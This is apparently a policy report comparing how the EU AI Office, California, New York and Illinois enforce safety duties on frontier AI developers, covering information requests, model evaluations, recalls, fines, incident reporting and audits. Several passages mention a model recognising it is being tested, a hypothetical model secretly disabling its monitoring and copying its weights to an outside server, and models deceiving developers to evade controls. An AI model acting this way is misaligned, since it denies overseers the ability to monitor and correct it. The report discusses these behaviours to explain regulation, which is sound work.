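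The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to an official FAQ cited by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm expects these dialogues to continue, perhaps more intensively, now that the Office has formal powers. The Act also allows but does not require the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" before each of the three steps below.

### Requests for information

*Article 91* lets the European Commission ask a company for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

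The Office headed its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but may not give a misleading answer, and the Commission must adopt a formal decision to make a reply compulsory. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can then impose a fine. But Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so a company that ignored the first request would risk a fine.

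### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model itself if the provider's information isn't enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it hasn't asked the provider for information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, also allows the Commission to ask for access to the model's weights (its parameters) and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. This access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees.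 The company can't impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can specify how fast the connection must be.

Testers can learn much more with a model's weights than by using it as customers do. Kestrel, the invented hacking model from the earlier examples, refuses many dangerous requests and is deployed behind a filter. Testers with only customer access would learn how well those safeguards work but little about what it could do without them. With the weights, they could remove the refusals and check the developer's reported score of 9 successful attacks out of 20. They might also find signs in the model's internal activity that it had recognised the test.

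The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluation, so that the company can't train on the test questions or work out what the regulator suspects.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably unavoidable because, as Christoph points out, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and some of the best will have gained their experience testing models for the companies that make them. A provider can object to the choice of expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

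Giving experts access to a model's weights creates a security risk, because each additional copy could be stolen. The regulation obliges experts to maintain security protocols, but a small research group is unlikely to match the defences of a company that spends billions. Testing the model on the provider's own servers would avoid making a copy, but the Commission would need to be sure that nobody was monitoring the tests.

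### Requiring changes, and recall

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can "request" a provider to do:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

"Request" is a polite word for an order, since the Commission can fine a company that doesn't comply.

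The first item covers documentation, copyright and the authorised representative, but not the duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. Suppose Kestrel's developer failed to report a serious incident. The Commission could fine the developer, but couldn't use the first item to order it to file the report. The Commission could use the second item to order it to reduce the risk, but only after an evaluation. This gap is strange because it affects the most dangerous models, though it may do little harm in practice, since the Commission could still get most of the missing facts through Article 91.

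The third item has the fewest written conditions. The Commission can order a recall when this is "necessary and appropriate", and the text doesn't require an evaluation first. The general EU principle of proportionality limits this power, as does Article 94, which borrows the safeguards of EU product law. The Commission must give its reasons and, unless the matter is too urgent, allow the company at least ten working days to respond.

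When a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). A recall would work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. If people have already downloaded the weights, the developer can stop distributing them but can't get the copies back.

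During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Kestrel's developer might promise to sell the full hacking abilities only to vetted security firms and to let outsiders test each new version. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

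Commitments are likely to make a model safer sooner than a fine would, because the company doesn't spend years in court denying wrongdoing. However, the Commission makes no finding that the company broke the law, so people harmed by the model have less to rely on if they sue. Christoph also warns that if the Office accepted vague assurances, other providers would conclude that it wants to avoid a fight. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a company breaks a binding commitment or if the commitment was based on misleading information.

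### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

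The same limit applies to all four grounds for a fine:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act
- ignoring an information request, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failing to carry out a measure required under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101 contains no such provision. The figures match a separate rule in the Act about misleading national authorities, which may explain the mistake. Under the lower maximum, a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk €200 million for hiding a bad test result and €600 million for the breach that the result revealed, so it would have a good reason to hide the result.

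The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It then sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and takes into account any commitments the company made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a company that appeals risks a larger one.

The maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals about eleven days' sales. This is lower than the limit under the EU's data-protection law (4%) or the Digital Services Act (6%), which regulates online platforms, though Christoph calculates that Alphabet could still be fined more than €9 billion. Fines of this size may not always deter companies. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion made an extra €1 billion by skipping tests and launching early, it would keep €400 million of that even after the maximum fine. The fine is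 an even weaker deterrent for a laboratory with billions from investors but very little revenue, because it would risk only €15 million. For companies like these, losing access to the European market is probably the more serious threat.

### How a case proceeds

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The regulation allows the Commission to request information, test a model or require measures before opening the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. A company that has received a request for information is therefore not necessarily subject to formal proceedings.

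Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and the Commission can disregard anything that arrives late. It can extend the deadline if the company asks in time and gives good reasons.

The company can also see the evidence. It receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they can't tell the company what they learn. These limits protect rivals and customers that have given the Commission confidential information, but they also mean that the engineers who know the model best may be unable to see some of the evidence about it.

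The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission might need such measures if, for example, somebody found the day after Kestrel's release that one sentence could defeat its safeguards, because a full evaluation would take too long.

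The Commission's power to impose interim measures may be open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention such measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write only "detailed arrangements" and safeguards for its evaluations and proceedings. A provider could argue that a procedural regulation can't create a new power. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly.

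The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. Each investigative step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a company hid an incident on 1 March 2027 and corrected the record the next day, the Commission would have until early March 2032. A request in February 2030 would extend this to February 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037 at the latest, not counting time spent in court. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October with a similar time limit and the same ten-year cap, which apparently apply to the AI products that the AI Office supervises as well as the models.

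### Who can raise the alarm

Complaints can help the Office find problems. A company that builds on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. A small software company may still hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace.

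The Scientific Panel can send the Office a "qualified alert", a more powerful form of complaint, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier, according to RGPD's *Article 90*. The European Commission appoints the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both worked on the Code's safety chapter.

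According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then use any of its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, which helps when experts outside a company suspect a danger but lack the evidence to prove it.

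On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI systems that help to improve themselves. The Commission has not announced any resulting alert. Requiring a majority of 60 people to back an alert is a sensible safeguard against acting on one expert's personal concern, but it is a slow way to respond to a model that is already causing harm.

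### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports. Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. She did not name the recipients. Her account and later Commission statements give the following picture:

| When | Who received questions | Subject |
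|---|---|---|
| August | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release |
| August | More than 30 companies | Copyright, including summaries of training content |
| By October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Security and the summer's incidents |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | The number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' response |

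The Commission asked how developers prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Virkkunen said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some.

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A missing summary is much easier to establish than a poor risk assessment, since anyone can check whether a summary exists. But some of these companies may have a good defence, because the duties don't apply until August 2027 to models already on the market before August 2025.

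Press accounts differ on which companies received which requests. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but describes the requests as covering safety and security as well as training. Virkkunen's account is more precise and probably reflects two separate sets of questions.

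It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received new requests in the autumn or were only then publicly named as recipients of earlier ones. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both after cyberattacks by AI systems. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating them. But in the Dublin speech behind that report, Bot Mutiny quotes Virkkunen as listing "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Those are almost exactly the subjects she had described in August, which suggests that at least some of the requests were the same. The November questions were certainly additional.

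The Commission has not said that it has opened formal proceedings, though "investigating" is a fair description in ordinary English. The November 2026 open letter that Uuk summarizes asked EU leaders to support the enforcement steps that can follow information requests, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

### Signatories and non-signatories

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among them. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

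Meta has not signed any part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still meet all its duties under the Act, using its own methods.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to signatories of the Code. Christoph notes that non-signatories can expect more information requests and will have to give more detailed answers. This is reasonable, because the Office already knows what a signatory has promised and can check its conduct against the Code, but has to learn a non-signatory's system from the beginning. This difference in treatment also gives companies a practical reason to sign.

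The Code can also make a signatory's violations easier to prove. If OpenAI, which signed the Code, reported a serious breach on the ninth day, the Office could point to the Code's five-day limit. For Meta, which did not sign, the Office would have to show that nine days was an "undue delay" under the Act. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, but the article doesn't specify that they should reduce it. A company that kept its commitments could expect a somewhat lower fine, but one that ignored them might not deserve a reduction.

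Signing has not spared companies from scrutiny so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers the Commission has publicly named, are both signatories. Borak reports that Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents, but the Commission hasn't published its list of recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether it is treating Meta more strictly.

### The Office's staff

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in AI safety, and that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

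If the upper tier had 15 providers, the most that the Code's drafters assumed, 38 people would work out to between two and three per provider. They would have to read the provider's safety framework and Model Reports, follow its incidents, and test its models if necessary. The provider may have hundreds of people working on the same questions. The Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to support its work on testing, and it can hire outside experts.

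The Commission wants 38 more staff for enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was already adding them, but the official quoted by Soares said the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with these posts, the Office would probably have fewer staff than its critics consider adequate. According to Christoph, Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

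Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. She told Soares that it shouldn't wait for a major incident, or neglect biological risks and loss of control because there has been no visible warning. This is good advice for systemic risk. But the Office has also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, and reading their answers takes staff time that it could otherwise spend on the most capable models.

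### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against very large online platforms. Those platforms' duties began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X that December. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of them produced a fine in the first year, but he thinks platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The Commission imposed the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

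By that standard, the AI Office isn't late. The first proceedings against platforms came four months after their duties began, and about four months had passed under the AI Act by early December 2026. The same pace would bring the first fine at the end of 2028. That delay might be tolerable for a platform whose design changes slowly, but an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then. Fines are therefore likely to punish old conduct, and the Commission will have to rely on evaluations, commitments and interim measures to address current dangers.

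The AI Office may be slower. Christoph notes that the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases. Measuring what a model can do is also harder than checking whether a platform has published a register of its advertisements, which was one of the issues in the case against X. Most of the companies are also American. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

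The Commission can sometimes act against an AI product under the Digital Services Act, which is older than the AI Act. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under that law over the chatbot Grok. The Digital Services Act allows higher fines than the AI Act and has a more experienced enforcement team, but it covers large platforms and search engines. It would not apply to a developer that sells its model only to other businesses.

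## How do California, New York and Illinois weigh the same duties?

California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report the most serious incidents, but let developers decide how much risk is too much. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. The governor vetoed it, and the law that replaced it became the model for the other two states.

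### The bill California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. Before releasing the model, it would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes, or comparably grave harm.

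The most important rule would have prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so a court could still have ruled against a developer that carefully followed a weak protocol.

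An earlier version of California's bill required "reasonable assurance" instead of reasonable care. Opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could be catastrophic, although the bill explicitly said it didn't require certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that this misreading probably contributed to the phrase's removal.

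SB 1047 also had much larger penalties than the laws that followed. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the market price of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of compute to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. The state's Attorney General could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

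Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

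These objections don't explain the replacement very well. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, excludes smaller models, and applies regardless of where customers use a model. The duties did change, partly because the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto recommended disclosure and incident reporting as ways to gather evidence.

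Industry opposition is another reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and lists the changes that narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns:

- The bill lost its requirement for annual independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
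- Developers' assessments of the models they use internally became confidential.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm.

The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. They were to start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the July 2025 version of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Anthropic supported the bill. Several trade groups still opposed it or wanted more changes, though the committee notes that some may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

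### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

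California's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's definition of systemic risk. Without safeguards, Kestrel, the invented hacking model from the earlier examples, would cause 16 extra ransomware attacks a year, costing €5 million each. No single attack would come near California's $1 billion threshold, and the gangs' direction of Kestrel might count as human oversight. Unless one attack could seriously injure more than 50 patients, California's law would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk, while the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it as cyber offence. California's definition also leaves out the large-scale manipulation that the Code covers.

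#### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of its own internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

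SB 53 covers topics close to those in the Code, but the Code also forbids signatories from releasing a model unless they find its risks acceptable. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't require the company to conclude that the risk is acceptable, or to hold the model back if it isn't.

#### The transparency report

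Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also use the report to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

In the pathogen example, a large developer in California would therefore have to publish a summary of the alarming result. In the EU, a signatory would send the AI Office the full result but could decide that a public summary was unnecessary. Californian developers can redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

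The EU regulator still gets far more information than California does. SB 53 doesn't require companies to give the state sample outputs, a justification for the release or an unredacted framework. It also gives no state body the power to test a model or order its withdrawal.

#### Internal use

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

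California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about unreleased models. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer has never put on the market. SB 53 applies to a company once it has started training a frontier model, and its incident form includes a question about whether internal use was involved, so a developer can't argue that an unreleased model is outside the law.

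#### Incidents

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
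- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last item doesn't require any harm, though it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. If Kestrel secretly disabled its monitoring and started copying its weights to an outside server, the developer would probably have to tell California even if an engineer stopped the transfer. The AI Act probably wouldn't require the developer to report the stopped transfer.

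Most other incidents are less likely to be reportable in California than in the EU. In the earlier example, a gang used Kestrel and a stolen login to shut down a hospital, and a patient died. The EU deadline for reporting this could be as short as two days. In California the developer might never have to report it, because the gang didn't get the weights, nobody lost control of the model, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the statute describes. SB 1047 would have covered more of these events, because its definition included autonomous behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

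#### Whistleblowers and false statements

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

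Under SB 53, a safety employee can report a danger that breaks no rule, which the EU's whistleblower directive doesn't clearly allow. But unlike SB 53, the directive covers contractors. Engineers outside the safety team have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 doesn't list the EU's AI Office as a recipient, so a safety engineer in San Francisco who reports to that office can't count on SB 53's protection.

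The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This ban matters more in California than a similar rule would in the EU, because the public and the state there depend heavily on what companies choose to write.

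#### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties on developers, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a provider of general-purpose models with annual revenue of $20 billion, the AI Act allows a fine of up to about $600 million, as much as 600 violations at the maximum state penalty. The state penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without risking it.

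### A plan the developer wrote itself

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. But the law doesn't set a minimum for what a developer must promise. Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes a promise not to release a model whose expected extra damage exceeds €10 million a year, then releases Kestrel with an estimate of €16 million. The Attorney General could sue. A rival that had set its limit at €200 million could release an identical model with the same estimate and comply fully.

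This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that promises to run 20 simulated attacks breaks its framework if it runs 15, while one that promises "appropriate testing" probably complies whether it runs 15 or 20. SB 1047 dealt with this by requiring protocols to be objective and detailed enough for an outsider to check, but SB 53 has no such requirement.

A company can also change its promise. Because the law allows 30 days to publish a modified framework, Kestrel's developer could apparently raise its limit, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It would run some legal risk in the meantime, since the old framework on its website might be a misleading statement. It would also have to summarise its risk assessment at release, and readers might notice that the summary differs from the published framework.

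A binding plan is still better than a voluntary one. Unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, SB 53 makes companies follow their plans as well as write them. Publication lets researchers compare companies, and a company that weakens its plan has to justify the change publicly. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies intact, so an injured person could use a company's published plan as evidence that it ignored a known danger.

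Signatories of the Code also set their own limits, but the AI Office can challenge a limit as too high, which California's Attorney General can't do under SB 53. These companies may well write one framework for both jurisdictions. Californians could then read a plan that European officials had reviewed, so each system would make up for part of what the other lacks.

### New York's changes

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the original text with California's.

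Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) differs in one small way. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which gives officials some basis for rejecting a vague plan.

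Companies will notice the change to the incident deadline most. From 1 January 2027, New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If Kestrel's developer discovered the secret copying at noon on 1 March, it would have to tell New York by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. However, New York uses California's definition of an incident, so the death in the hospital would probably still go unreported.

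New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying its share of the costs. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years. This is a registration duty, so the office doesn't have to approve any model.

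The office can make rules, and a company needs its agreement to use an alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the company picks the schedule. Over time these powers may matter more than the deadline, because the office could learn from the first reports and ask for better ones. According to BillTrack50 (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

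### Illinois's audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) repeats many of California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as in New York, with reports going to both the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The law also adds to companies' duties on internal whistleblower reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

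Illinois's main addition is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the law has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. California dropped roughly the same requirement, which would have started two years later than Illinois's.

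Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. That is fair, because an auditor with access to company records could discover that Kestrel's developer had run 15 simulated attacks after promising 20. But a compliance audit checks whether the developer followed the rules and kept its promises, so it wouldn't necessarily establish whether 20 attacks were enough or whether €10 million was a sensible limit. The developer also hires the auditor, who therefore has the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators that companies choose under the Code.

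Under the EU's Code, outside evaluators normally test a model before its release, but they don't audit the whole company. Illinois requires a yearly audit of the company but no outside test of each model. A developer subject to both would be checked fairly thoroughly, although the first Illinois audits may cover models the developer has already replaced.

The table compares the duties of large developers in the three states with those of companies that have signed the EU's Code.

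| Duty | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Full copy to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public |
| Release decision | Only if the company finds the risk acceptable | Company describes its process | Company describes its process in detail | Similar to California |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
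| Outside checks | Evaluation of each model, with exceptions | Company discloses any use of evaluators | Company discloses any use of evaluators | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to replace or suspend state AI laws. The law firm Jones Walker notes that President Trump signed an executive order against these laws in December 2025, days before Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. Illinois still went ahead with its own law seven months later.

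A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's claim about the president is well supported, but its claim about agencies is a little too broad, because Congress can give an agency the power to override state rules.

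The most ambitious proposal in Congress came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan on 4 June 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page bill would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

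This might be a good exchange if only audits mattered. If the freeze began in January 2027 and covered Illinois's law, it would suspend two annual audits, while the bill could add up to six federal ones. But the states would lose any duty the federal bill didn't replace. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, despite Trahan's involvement, and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

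The governors who signed these laws have presented them as a response to federal inaction. Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said before signing SB 315 that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar provision. A single federal deadline could therefore replace California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one without removing the duty to report.

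Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after November's midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The federal government may also be restricting models without a published standard. If ARI is right that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, the administration is using a stronger power than any in SB 53, which lets developers release a model once they have published the required documents.

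## How do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom weigh them?

China puts the most weight on risk management before release, and officials rather than the developer decide whether a public AI service is safe enough to launch. South Korea requires developers of very large models to manage risk, but its fines are small. Japan relies on cooperation, although its government plans to add compulsory duties. The United Kingdom tests the models that companies agree to share. A developer that ignored all four systems could lose the Chinese market but would risk only a small fine in South Korea and bad publicity in Japan and the United Kingdom.

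### China: approval before release

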